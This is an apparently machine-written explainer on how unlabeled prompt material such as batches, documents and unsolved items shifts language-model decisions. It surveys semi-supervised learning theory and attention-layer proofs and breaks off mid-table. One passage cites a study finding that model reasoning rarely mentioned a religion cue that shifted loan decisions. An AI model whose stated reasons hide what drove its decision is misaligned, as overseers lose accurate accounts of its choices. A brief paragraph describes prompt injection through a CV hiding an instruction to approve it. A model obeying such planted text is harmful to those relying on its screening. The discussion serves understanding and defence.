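# How unlabeled context influences the decisions of in-context learners

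## What unlabeled context is, and what it means for it to steer a model

A large language model computes its answer from everything in its prompt, the text it receives before it begins to write. A prompt usually contains an instruction and may include a few solved examples. It often also includes other material, such as unanswered items, a news article, a log file, or the earlier turns of a conversation. Unlabeled context is prompt material that contains neither an answer nor an instruction. Machine learning researchers study when and how such material changes a model's answers.

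Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' messages into "billing" and "technical fault". One customer writes, "The app froze and I paid twice." Given only this message, the model answers "billing". The company then adds twenty other messages to the prompt, most of them about an app that freezes, and asks about the original message again. The model now answers "technical fault", even though the added messages contain no category labels and no instructions for the model.

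That example is invented, but *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a real one. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, graded a student's one-sentence answer about the range of conditions an organism tolerates. When the answer was alone in the prompt, the model graded it correct with probability 0.97. In a random batch of 25 student answers, the model graded it partly correct with probability 1.00, and in another random batch it graded it correct again. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict within a batch. Developers build such batches to save money, because putting b items in each prompt cuts the number of model calls for N items from N to N/b (*Batch Prompting*, 2023).

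The one difference between the two cases is that the company asked about a single message, while Qwen3-4B had to grade the whole batch. When it reached this answer, the fourteenth, its context also held the thirteen grades it had just written. A batch like this therefore mixes unlabeled inputs with something very like pseudo-labels, which are provisional answers that a learner assigns to unlabeled inputs and then learns from.

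### In-context learning and attention

A model learns in context when it adapts to a task using material in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. In a typical example, the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". The two pairs are labeled examples, which are inputs shown with their answers. "Goodbye" is the query, the input the model has to answer.

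Most theory covers only this case, but *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that in-context learning should include any sequence task in which earlier context lowers the error of later predictions. This includes following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. It also includes prompts that show problems without their solutions, which can improve a model's performance, perhaps because the problems cue a skill the model already has. Under this broader definition, an input without an output is still evidence about the task, whereas it would contribute nothing if in-context learning meant only copying a relation from input–output pairs.

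The part of the model through which other material reaches the query is attention, the central operation of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each position in the text by a vector, a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it can see:

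$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is what position j contributes, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well positions i and j match. The layer computes this score from their current vectors using trained parameters. This version is called softmax attention, and its weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Theorists often study linear attention instead, which uses the scores themselves as weights and is easier to analyze.

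Suppose a labeled "billing" message contributes +1, a labeled "technical fault" message contributes −1, and an unlabeled message contributes 0. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a study of small transformers, similarly replaces a missing label with a vector of zeros. If the exponentiated scores between the query and the two labeled messages are 3 and 1, softmax attention gives (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which favors "billing". Adding an unlabeled message whose exponentiated score is 4 changes the result to (3 − 1 + 0)/8 = 0.25. This still favors "billing", but half as strongly, because the unlabeled message receives half the attention weight. In linear attention, the unlabeled message adds zero, so the result does not change. In a deeper model, the first layer can mix the unlabeled message into the vector that represents the query. The second layer then compares a different vector with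 the labeled examples, which can change even the sign of the result.

Most language models also restrict attention to earlier positions. *JevBench* (2026), a consistency test for models that return decisions with probabilities, found the effect of this restriction in OpenThai-SystemOne, which puts all the questions of a request in one sequence. Adding or removing questions at the end never changed the answers to earlier ones, but reversing the order left the answers unchanged in only 13% of tests. Nineteen other models passed every test of this kind. When a system processes each question separately, one question cannot affect the answer to another.

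### A definition of steering

Given a query x, labeled examples D and unlabeled material U, a model assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | x, D, U). Without U, the probability is p(y | x, D). U steers the model if these two probabilities differ for some y. The same definition covers replacing U with other unlabeled material U′. The instruction stays the same in both conditions being compared, and D may be empty, as it is in many everyday uses of language models.

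In interpretability research, "steering" commonly means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in some direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. Steering by context changes only the prompt.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because almost any edit to a prompt slightly changes some probability. Xie and Alanwar tested five small models on grading short answers and judging the harm in online comments. A new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions, but trivial edits, such as renaming the items, changed up to 8.4%. So a claim that the content of U steers a model needs a control arm, a comparison condition that differs from the tested one only in the feature whose effect the experimenter wants to measure.

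A changed probability is also not yet a changed decision. If "billing" falls from 0.97 to 0.75, the message still goes to the billing team; if it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, it goes elsewhere. Small shifts can nevertheless add up to many changed decisions. Xie and Alanwar work this out for a model in which each item has a normally distributed score and the decision depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. If a change of context accounts for a share D′ of the variance of the scores, and the threshold sits at the median, the share of decisions that change is approximately

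$$\frac{\sqrt{2D'}}{\pi}$$

for small D′. One percent of the variance is enough to change 4.5% of decisions, and ten percent changes 14.4%. The square root appears because an item changes sides when its distance from the threshold is smaller than the shift, and the typical size of a shift is a standard deviation, not a variance. The formula assumes that plenty of items lie near the threshold. Where few do, the effect runs the other way: on restaurant and shop reviews, a new batch changed the number of stars for 16–21% of items but changed the decision "four stars or more" for under 4%.

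Influence is helpful if it moves the model toward the correct answer and harmful if it moves it away. The distinction needs a correct answer, so it has no use for questions of taste, and for a whole set of queries it also depends on what each error costs. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to decide from titles and abstracts which studies belong in a literature review. In one review of 2,048 studies, going from one study per prompt to twenty corrected 29 decisions and spoiled 85. Yet the F2 score, which weights missed studies more heavily than false alarms, rose from 0.37 to 0.46. All 29 corrections recovered relevant studies, while 72 of the 85 new errors only let irrelevant ones in. (Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the experiment did not measure for this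 comparison.)

Steering is silent when the model's output does not mention the material that caused it. A one-word answer mentions nothing, so silence is informative only when the model also writes out its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) uses a related but different test. It calls a factor unverbalized if the factor systematically changes decisions but the written reasoning rarely cites it as a justification. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating it does not. In the paper's loan-approval task, a sentence about an applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. If the reasoning repeated that sentence and then argued only about debt, religion would be unverbalized by the paper's test, but the steering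 would not be silent. The sentence was also part of the query, so the case illustrates silence but is not evidence about neighboring material.

### What counts as unlabeled

An unlabeled input is an input of the same kind as the query, shown without its answer. The twenty unsorted messages are unlabeled inputs. They show what customers write, but a learner can use them to find the right category only by assuming that the way messages group together is related to the way the company sorts them.

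Instruction-free text is any other prompt material that doesn't tell the model to do anything, such as an article, a log, or a list. It may still state facts or opinions, so an article that argues for a view is not unlabeled in the strict sense. Suppose the query is whether a city should close its center to cars, and the prompt contains an editorial in favor. The editorial answers the query and gives reasons, even though it has no field marked "answer". A model that leans toward "yes" after such a text may be treating it as testimony, which is sometimes the right thing to do. That shift can be explained without a theory of unlabeled data, and the experiment would not confirm one.

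The distinction between labeled and unlabeled context is not always clear. An unsorted message that ends with "your colleague told me this is a billing matter" includes its own label. If someone picks the twenty messages by topic, the selection can also give a hint that no single message contains.

Unlabeled context does not include text that carries an instruction. Such text is used in prompt injection, which has its own literature. In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material that a system will later feed to a model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The distinction rests on the content of the text, because the model processes both kinds in the same way. As David C stresses, a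 language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions; it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

### Inductive, semi-supervised and transductive learning

Whether unlabeled inputs should change an answer depends on the kind of learning involved. For example, in a row of points on a number line, the point at 0 is black, the point at 10 is white, and the query is the point at 6.

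An inductive learner forms a rule for all possible inputs, then applies it to new ones. From the two labeled points alone, the obvious rule puts the boundary midway between them, at 5, so the query at 6 is white. Other uncolored points make no difference, because the learner fixed its rule without them. If every in-context learner worked this way, steering by unlabeled inputs would always be a malfunction.

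Semi-supervised learning uses a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled inputs. If we add uncolored points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, a simple learner can repeatedly pick the uncolored point closest to a colored one and give it the same color. Black spreads from 0 to 5, and the point at 9 turns white. The query at 6 is now at distance 1 from a black point and 3 from a white one, so it comes out black. The answer has changed even though nobody supplied a new label. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), a textbook chapter, calls the general form of this procedure self-learning and traces it to the 1960s. The new answer is better only if colors follow the clusters, and the same chapter warns that unlabeled data can also lower a learner's accuracy.

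Transductive learning uses a whole set of given inputs to predict their answers, without producing a general rule. On the number line, the learner colors the points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 but doesn't settle what color a point at 7.2 would have. *Learning by Transduction* (2013) describes this as inference "from particular to particular". The aim is to avoid unnecessary work, and *Machine Learning* (2025) calls a rule for every conceivable input overkill when only a few predictions are needed. Transduction overlaps with semi-supervised learning, but they are not the same. A semi-supervised learner may well produce a general rule, such as "black below 7", and *Learning by Transduction* mostly treats the case of a single test point, where there are no other unlabeled inputs to influence the prediction.

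A transformer that answers a query from its prompt looks transductive, since it goes from the prompt to the answer without storing a rule in its weights. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way. Its prompt holds m labeled pairs and n − m unlabeled points, and the predicted label of each unlabeled point depends on all n inputs. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) and *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) prove results about prompts of the same type. In these papers, as in the older statistical theory and in experiments that train small transformers on artificial data, "unlabeled" has the strict sense of inputs given without their labels. Experiments on large language models use more varied material. Some show the model problems without solutions,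 which are unlabeled in the strict sense. Most put documents, conversation histories or other questions in the prompt, and this material may itself state or suggest an answer. Studies of attacks and of detection use both kinds of material.

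## Learning theory: when unlabeled data can change a decision

On the number line, uncolored points changed the predicted color of the query at 6 only because the learner assumed that near neighbors share a color. Bayesian probability theory expresses the need for such an assumption as an exact condition. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

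### The Bayesian condition

Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, describes a classifier with two unknowns. One, θ, fixes the rule from input to answer, p(y | x, θ). The other, μ, fixes how often each kind of input turns up, p(x | μ). After labeled examples D and unlabeled inputs U, the posterior is

$$p(\theta,\mu \mid D,U)\;\propto\; p(\theta,\mu)\prod_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\prod_{x_j\in D,\,U} p(x_j\mid \mu)$$

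The unlabeled inputs appear only in the last product, which contains μ but not θ. Suppose the prior treats the two unknowns as independent, so that p(θ, μ) = p(θ) p(μ). The whole expression then splits into a factor for θ and a factor for μ, and U sits entirely in the factor for μ. The learner's belief about the rule is the same with or without U. Since it predicts by averaging p(y | x, θ) over that belief,

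$$p(y\mid x,D,U)=p(y\mid x,D)$$

So U cannot steer this learner, whatever it contains and however much of it there is.

The argument fails if the prior links the two unknowns, as in p(θ, μ) = p(θ | μ) p(μ). Unlabeled inputs change the belief about μ, which can change the belief about the rule through p(θ | μ). A generative classifier has such a link built in. It models what the inputs of each class look like, p(x | y), and how common each class is, p(y), and gets its rule from these by Bayes' formula. The distribution of all inputs is then the mixture Σ p(y) p(x | y). The same parameters determine both the mixture and the rule, so an unlabeled input is evidence about both.

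Pseudo-labels do not remove this condition. Seeger considers a learner whose prior treats the labeling rule as independent of the input distribution. The learner guesses the label of a new input from its current belief about the rule, then updates that belief on the guess. The guess adds no information, so if the learner becomes more confident, it has mistaken its own guess for evidence.

### A worked example with two boundaries

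Suppose that inputs are numbers and that an input's label is positive if the input lies above a boundary. The boundary is at 0 or 0.7, with equal prior probability. The query is 0.4, so its label is positive only if the boundary is at 0.

Suppose also that inputs tend to avoid the true boundary. Each input falls near the true boundary with probability 0.02, near the other candidate with probability 0.2, and elsewhere with probability 0.78. An unlabeled input near 0 is therefore ten times more probable if the boundary is at 0.7 than if it is at 0 (0.2 against 0.02). Three independent unlabeled inputs near 0 multiply the odds in favor of 0.7 by 10³, from even to 1000 to 1. The probability of "negative" for the query rises from 0.5 to 1000/1001, or about 0.999.

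A strong prior slows this down without preventing it. The last column starts from odds of 99 to 1 for a boundary at 0.

| Unlabeled inputs near 0 | Factor in favor of 0.7 | P(negative), equal prior | P(negative), prior 99 to 1 for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

Inputs that fall elsewhere are equally probable under both hypotheses, so they don't affect the prediction. An input near 0.7 cancels the effect of one near 0. If the distribution of inputs doesn't depend on where the boundary lies, every factor is 1 and the probability of the query's label stays at 0.5.

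A learner that assumes the link when there is none will be overconfident. After three inputs near 0, it will assign a probability of 0.999 to one boundary, but if the two boundaries are equally likely and the inputs don't depend on which is correct, it will be wrong half the time. The factor of ten per input also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the population, so it is unjustified if someone, such as an attacker, chose them.

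### Assumptions that create the link

Most semi-supervised methods rely on some version of three assumptions. Under the cluster assumption, as Seeger states it, two inputs should have the same label if a path connects them without leaving regions where inputs are common. Under the low-density assumption, the decision boundary should lie where inputs are rare. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) expresses this as the condition that p(x) should be small where p(y | x) equals 0.5. The two-boundary example relies on this assumption.

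The manifold assumption applies to inputs that have many measured features but vary in only a few ways. Photographs of a cup on a turntable contain millions of pixel values, but one number, the angle, determines them all, so the photographs lie along a curve in the space of possible images. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect* (Sinha and Belkin, 2007) describes the assumption as a choice of distance: a learner should measure how close two inputs are along the curve or surface, and unlabeled inputs show where that curve or surface lies.

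These assumptions can mislead even when the data look favorable. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) considers two classes that each form a bell curve, one centered at 0 and a broader one centered at 4. The best boundary is where the curves cross, and its error is about 0.17. A boundary at the point of lowest density, which lies further toward the broader class, has an error of about 0.21. These figures seem to add the error rates of the two classes; if the classes were equally common, the overall errors would be half as large. If both curves instead have standard deviation 1 and are centered at 0 and 2, the best boundary is at 1, where the density is highest.

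More unlabeled data would not correct such a mistake, because it can show where the clusters are but not whether the labels follow them. Seeger notes that in supervised learning the prior matters less as labels accumulate, until it hardly affects the predictions. In unsupervised learning the prior assumptions always have a strong effect, because no data set has an "interesting" structure independent of how someone chose to describe and compare its items.

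### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) propose deciding in advance whether to expect a link by looking at how the data were generated. They distinguish between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects does not depend on how often each cause occurs.

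In causal prediction, the input x is the cause and the answer y is the effect. The rule p(y | x) is then the causal mechanism, and by assumption p(x) carries no information about it. This assumption is Seeger's independent prior with a physical justification. Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this setting.

Anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect. For example, someone writes a digit intending it to be a 7, and a classifier has to recover that intention from the image. The independent parts are now p(y), how often people write each digit, and p(x | y), how they write it. The rule p(y | x) and the input distribution p(x) are both built from those two parts, so they usually carry information about each other. Semi-supervised learning is therefore possible in principle, as *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption*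 (2019) puts it, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

The two tasks from the previous section fall on different sides of this line. A customer's problem causes the message, so the way other messages group together can be real evidence about the category. A grade, by contrast, results from the student's answer and a marking scheme. If the scheme is fixed, other students' answers contain no information about the correct grade, and the change in Qwen3-4B's verdict from one batch to another had no justification of this kind. (A teacher who adjusts the scheme after reading the whole class's answers would restore the link.)

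Schölkopf and colleagues checked the idea against published results but proved no theorems. On 26 standard classification data sets, self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own pseudo-labels, lowered the error on several anticausal or confounded sets but did not significantly lower it on any of the three causal ones. For regression, which predicts a number, they sorted 31 data sets before analyzing them. Semi-supervised regression reduced the error on all seven anticausal sets (p = 0.0156, the smallest possible value for this kind of two-sided test with seven data sets). It usually made little difference on the nine causal sets (p = 0.65). These results are in the predicted direction, but the samples are small and the researchers described their sorting as subjective. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for natural language processing.

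Schölkopf and colleagues note that even when p(y | x) stays the same, a learner with limited data may prefer a simple function that fits well only where inputs are common. If the inputs move elsewhere, it may need a different simple function. For instance, someone approximating a curve with a straight line should choose a different line for each stretch of the curve. So unlabeled inputs can usefully change a prediction in the causal direction if the learner cannot represent the true rule. But *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) shows, in a simple Bayesian model, that observing extra causes without their effects does not help in learning the mechanism and may slow it down.

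### The case for transduction

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gave a different reason for using unlabeled inputs. He argued that people should not solve a problem by first solving a harder one, such as finding a general rule just to label a few inputs.

Vapnik's method extends the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the labeled classes. The transductive version chooses the boundary and the missing labels together, so that the margin is as wide as possible over labeled and unlabeled inputs alike. For a linear boundary with direction w (of length 1) and offset b, and labels of +1 or −1, it solves

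$$\max_{w,\,b}\;\max_{\text{labels of }U}\;\min_{i\in D,\,U}\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)$$

On the number line, with a black point at 0 and a white point at 10, the ordinary method puts the boundary at 5 and labels the query at 6 white. With uncolored points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the widest gap runs from 6 to 9. The transductive method puts the boundary in the middle of that gap, at 7.5, so it labels the query black.

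Exact search is slow because even twenty unlabeled inputs allow about a million combinations of labels. *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1999) made the method practical with a greedy search. According to Seeger, this search is much faster but can get stuck on a poor solution. In a later chapter, *Transductive Support Vector Machines*, Joachims explains the benefit by saying that the margin on the test inputs can be useful prior information, particularly for text. This is a form of the low-density assumption. Joachims's explanation suggests that the gain comes from a link between inputs and labels, and that skipping the step of learning a general rule contributes little.

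Seeger doubted Vapnik's argument for a similar reason. A learner has to assume some function that covers both labeled and unlabeled inputs in order to connect them, and a Bayesian makes the same predictions whether it predicts the missing labels directly or infers a general rule first. Seeger also knew of no result connecting the wider margin on unlabeled inputs to a lower error rate. Six years later, Ben-David and colleagues reviewed the error guarantees for transduction and found none strictly better than those for ordinary supervised learning.

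### How much unlabeled data can help

Ben-David and colleagues also asked what unlabeled data are worth when nothing connects them to the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any finite U could supply, and counted the labeled examples it needs in the worst case. Take a single boundary on a line and error-free labels. To keep the error below ε except with probability δ, a supervised learner needs at most

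$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labeled examples, and a learner that knows the input distribution needs at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln 2}{2\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 1% and a failure probability δ of 5%, the learner needs 300 labeled examples without knowledge of the input distribution and 185 with it. The ratio approaches 2 as δ shrinks, and a matching lower bound shows that no other use of the input distribution can do substantially better.

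The proof stretches or squeezes the number line to make any smooth distribution even. A boundary remains a boundary afterward, so clusters and gaps on the line don't change how many labels the worst case requires. Ben-David and colleagues proved similar constant-factor limits for noisy labels and for rules made of several intervals, and conjectured that such a limit holds for every family of rules. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) presents a result in the other direction, against the general belief that, without assumptions about the labels, unlabeled data only slightly reduces the number of labels needed.

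The learner that achieves this saving places the boundary between the last positive and the first negative example so that half of the intervening inputs fall on each side. It does this to limit its worst possible error, whereas a Bayesian with an independent prior would put the boundary in the middle of its belief about where the boundary lies. The learner's answer to a query in that gap therefore depends on the unlabeled inputs, even though it assumes nothing about how labels relate to clusters. So a decision that changes with the unlabeled inputs does not prove that the learner assumes labels follow clusters.

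With a cluster assumption, the gain can be much larger, but only under some conditions. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) studies inputs that fall into regions with sharp edges, where the answer varies smoothly inside each region but may jump between them. In d dimensions, neighboring inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart among n labeled inputs and m^(−1/d) apart among m unlabeled ones. The gain depends on how these distances compare with the gap between the regions.

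Suppose a unit square contains ten labeled and a million unlabeled inputs. The labeled inputs lie roughly 0.3 apart and the unlabeled ones 0.001 apart (somewhat more with logarithmic factors). If the gap is 0.05, only the unlabeled inputs reveal it, so semi-supervised learning does better than supervised learning. If the gap is 0.5, the labeled inputs are enough, and if it is 0.0001, neither set reveals it. This explains why earlier theorists disagreed. For any fixed gap, enough labels make unlabeled inputs unnecessary, but for any fixed number of labels, some gaps are too narrow for the labeled inputs to reveal.

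The required number of unlabeled inputs is hard to reach in a prompt. Singh and colleagues' table of error rates assumes that m, the number of unlabeled inputs, is much larger than n^(2d), where n is the number of labeled inputs and d is the number of dimensions. For ten labeled inputs, that means far more than 10,000 unlabeled ones in two dimensions and far more than 10²⁰ in ten. Texts vary along many more than ten dimensions. Unlabeled inputs may still help in smaller numbers, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

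Still stronger assumptions bring the number of labels down to a handful. Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, assume that the learner knows exactly how the inputs of each class are distributed. If it lacks only the proportions of the classes, the value of a labeled example relative to an unlabeled one is the ratio of their Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a sample determines an unknown quantity. If the learner also doesn't know which distribution belongs to which class, labels become indispensable. Sinha and Belkin state the resulting gap between the learner's error and the lowest possible error, for l labeled and u unlabeled examples, as

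$$O\!\left(\frac1u\right)+e^{-Dl+o(l)}$$

This holds when u grows faster than the cube of l. The constant D is larger when the classes overlap less. If D = ln 2, for example, each further label halves the second term, so ten labels divide it by about a thousand. Reducing the first term by as much takes about a thousand times as many unlabeled inputs. This is why Castelli and Cover call labels "exponentially more valuable". The unlabeled inputs determine the class proportions, which affect where the boundary should go, and a few labels then show which class is on each side. A language model may already encode the meaning of the word "billing", which could replace the labels. Seeger considered the starting assumption too strong to be met in practice, since even unlimited unlabeled data may not reveal the separate class distributions.

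Sinha and Belkin examine a model that is only approximately right. If the true classes differ from the model by ε, labels reduce the error exponentially fast until it is within about ε of the best possible, and only slowly after that. Beyond a certain number, more unlabeled inputs do not reduce the error.

They can even increase it, a risk that Cozman and Cohen, in a chapter of the textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), trace to asymptotic bias, an error that remains however much data the learner collects. The cause is visible in what a generative classifier maximizes. If a share λ of the data has labels, the average it maximizes is

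$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta)\big]$$

When λ is close to zero, the best θ is the one that describes the inputs best, whether or not it separates the classes. Suppose that half the customers write in English and half in Spanish, and that language affects the words far more than the topic does. Given ten labeled and 10,000 unlabeled messages, a model with two clusters will separate the languages. If billing problems are equally common in both languages, the clusters identify them no better than chance, whereas the ten labels alone might have produced a usable rule. If the model is correct, the same θ is best for both terms given enough data.

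### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

All these results concern algorithms that someone designed to learn from data. A language model only continues text, so applying them to a prompt requires a reason to think that continuing text amounts to inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, supply one. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how the text tends to run: name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. Given a prompt, its prediction is

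$$p(\text{output}\mid \text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid \text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid \text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the posterior favors biographies, and "Marie Curie was" receives the continuation "Polish".

Xie and colleagues prove that this works for documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. A prompt of unrelated examples is an unnatural document, since a biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model's error still approaches the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, provided that the information each example gives to distinguish the right concept from the alternatives outweighs the confusion caused by the unnatural transitions between examples.

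For unlabeled context, the important feature of this account is that one concept generates both the inputs and the outputs. That is the link that Seeger's condition requires. If the items in a prompt are roughly independent given the concept, the posterior odds between two concepts are

$$\frac{p(\theta_1\mid D,U)}{p(\theta_2\mid D,U)}\approx\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}\cdot\frac{p(D\mid\theta_1)}{p(D\mid\theta_2)}\cdot\frac{p(U\mid\theta_1)}{p(U\mid\theta_2)}$$

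The last factor plays the same role as the factor of 1000 in the two-boundary example. A list of bare names would favor biographies over recipes, although it might do little to decide whether a nationality or an occupation should come next. In a related result, Xie and colleagues prove that the expected error falls as the examples get longer, even when concepts are too similar to tell apart completely, so the inputs themselves carry useful information. Their theorems cover only inputs paired with outputs, and extending the result to inputs without outputs is an inference from the model's structure. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* points out that earlier theory of in-context learning dealt exclusively with fully labeled prompts, and it addresses that gap with proofs for attention layers.

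The theory also assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training data. It doesn't establish whether a transformer carries out the calculation, or how it would. Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. A theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain that difference. Nobody has written down the prior that a real language model gets from its training text. For the customer messages, that prior might link categories to topics, to writing style or to nothing at all, and the theory doesn't predict how large the shift would be or whether it would be toward the right answer.

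Instruction-free text fits the same equation but affects the prediction differently, through the first term under the integral. For example, an article stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw makes "Polish" more probable because of its content, even if the model is already certain of the concept. The theorems about semi-supervised learning do not cover that kind of shift.

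## Proofs for attention layers: one layer ignores unlabeled inputs, two can use them

Bayesian theory describes how an ideal learner would treat unlabeled inputs, but a transformer is limited by what its layers can compute. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, by Yingcong Li and colleagues, analyzes this limit for attention layers in one simple classification task. A single layer of linear attention with the best possible weights ignores unlabeled inputs. A model with two or more layers can use them, and they can then reverse its answer.

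### Two clusters with missing labels

Each prompt poses a new problem. A random direction μ, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, separates the two classes. Positive inputs scatter around μ and negative inputs around −μ:

$$x_i = y_i^{*}\,\mu + \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $y_i^{*}$ is the true class, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Each label appears in the prompt with probability p and is otherwise replaced by 0. The query comes last, also with 0 in place of its label. Because μ changes from prompt to prompt, the model can't store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the context.

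In this task the class produces the input, as in anticausal prediction. The same μ determines both where the inputs lie and how to label them, which is the link that Seeger's condition requires. An ideal learner would therefore use the unlabeled inputs.

Let X be the table of inputs, one per row, and y the column of visible labels. The simplest useful thing a linear attention layer can do is to compare the query x with every input and add up the labels, weighted by similarity:

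$$\sum_i (x\cdot x_i)\,y_i = x^\top X^\top y$$

If the sum is above zero, the model answers "positive". Unlabeled inputs, with $y_i = 0$, add nothing, as in the earlier billing example.

### Why the best single layer drops them

A layer can also pass on the inputs themselves, not only their labels. The full output of one layer is the sum of two parts:

$$a = x^\top W X^\top y, \qquad b = x^\top\!\left(V X^\top X\,u + m\,w\right)$$

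The matrices W and V and the vectors u and w come from training, and m is the number of labeled examples. A single layer can respond to unlabeled inputs because they appear in b through $X^\top X$. But Theorem 1 shows that the weights with the lowest average squared error make b zero, so a layer with those weights ignores unlabeled inputs.

The reason is a symmetry. For every prompt there is an equally probable one with the same inputs and all the labels reversed, because μ and −μ are equally probable. The correct answer is reversed too. Part a changes sign between the two prompts, as it should, but part b stays the same, since it doesn't depend on which class is which. If the correct answers are +1 and −1, the average squared error over the pair is

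$$\tfrac12\left[(a+b-1)^2 + (-a+b+1)^2\right] = (a-1)^2 + b^2$$

A nonzero b only adds error. Unlabeled inputs could help if the model multiplied them by the labels, but a single layer multiplies $X^\top X$ only by u, which is the same for every prompt.

This leaves the rule sgn(x · μ̂), where μ̂ is the average of the labeled inputs after flipping the sign of those with negative labels. With enough labels, it is as accurate as any rule that uses only labeled data.

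Theorem 1 applies only to the best weights. If training leaves b nonzero, a single layer will still change its answer when the unlabeled inputs change. This would be a defect in this task, because the change is as likely to hurt as to help.

### Label propagation

With two layers, the model can use the first to give the unlabeled inputs provisional labels. Li and colleagues call this label propagation. Each layer before the last updates the whole column of labels:

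$$y \;\leftarrow\; y + c\,XX^\top y$$

Entry j of $XX^\top y$ is $\sum_i (x_j\cdot x_i)\,y_i$, the same similarity-weighted sum as before, but computed for input j instead of the query. An unlabeled input that resembles positive examples gets a positive number in place of its 0. The last layer then predicts from all the inputs, including the unlabeled ones.

A small example in two dimensions shows how this can reverse an answer. The prompt has one labeled example, a positive point at (0.6, 0.8), and the query is (0.5, −0.6). A single layer gives the score

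$$0.5\times 0.6 - 0.6\times 0.8 = -0.18$$

so the answer is "negative". Now add four unlabeled points, two at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), and let c = 1. In a single layer, the score is still −0.18. With two layers, the first one changes the labels as follows:

- Each point at (1, 0) has similarity 0.6 to the labeled example, so its label goes from 0 to 0.6.
- Each point at (−1, 0) has similarity −0.6, so its label goes from 0 to −0.6.
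- The labeled example has similarity 1 to itself, so its label goes from 1 to 2.

The class direction, which is the sum of all inputs multiplied by their new labels, is then

$$2\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 2(0.6)(1,\,0) + 2(-0.6)(-1,\,0) = (3.6,\,1.6)$$

The query's score is 0.5 × 3.6 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.84, and the answer is "positive".

The extra layer alone does not cause the reversal. Without the unlabeled points, the same step gives the direction (1.2, 1.6) and the score −0.36, which is still negative. Nor does the average position of the unlabeled points matter here, since they average to (0, 0). What matters is the line they lie along:

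| Unlabeled points | Class direction | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 1.6) | −0.36 | negative |
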